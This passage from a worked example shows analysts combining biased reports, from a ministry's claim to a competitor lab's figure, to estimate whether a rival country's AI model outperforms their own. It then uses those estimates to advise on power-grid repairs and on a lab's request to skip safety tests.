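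The weight is 36 ÷ (36 + 36) = 0.5, and the estimate is 144 + 0.5 × (160 − 5 − 144) = 149.5. A state newspaper and two ministry contractors also report 160, but the analysts ignore them because all three got the number from the ministry. A private laboratory that wants the same public money puts the score at 143. The analysts guess that such competitors understate by 4 on average, with a spread of 8, so they raise its figure to 147.

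| Stage | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 144 | 6 |
| After the ministry's 160 | 149.5 | 4.2 |
| After the competitor's 143 | 149 | 3.7 |

The best model in the analysts' own country scores 152. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the rival is ahead has risen from about 9% to about 21%. If the analysts had accepted the ministry's claim in full, they would have put the rival eight points ahead.

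The hacking claim needs the first method. Before the announcement, the analysts put the chance that the model could do this at 20%. They estimate that a state with such a model would announce it only 20% of the time, since doing so would lead its targets to strengthen their defences. A state without one might bluff 25% of the time. The announcement therefore lowers their estimate slightly, to 17%.

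The analysts recommend fixing the known flaws in the country's power grid, because the repairs would cost 2 and are worth making if they have more than a 4% chance of preventing a loss of 50. The country's leading laboratory also asks to skip some safety tests, claiming that the rival has overtaken it. The analysts advise against this because the rival probably hasn't.

Finally, the analysts check how much their results depend on their guesses. If they had kept the spread of the ministry's bias at 3.6 instead of raising it to 6, the ministry's report would have had a weight of about 0.74, and the chance that the rival was ahead would have been about 42%, twice as high. Unlike the advice on the power grid, the advice on safety tests depends on that chance, and it rests partly on four old scores. Before the laboratory asks again, the analysts should find out how the ministry produces its numbers.
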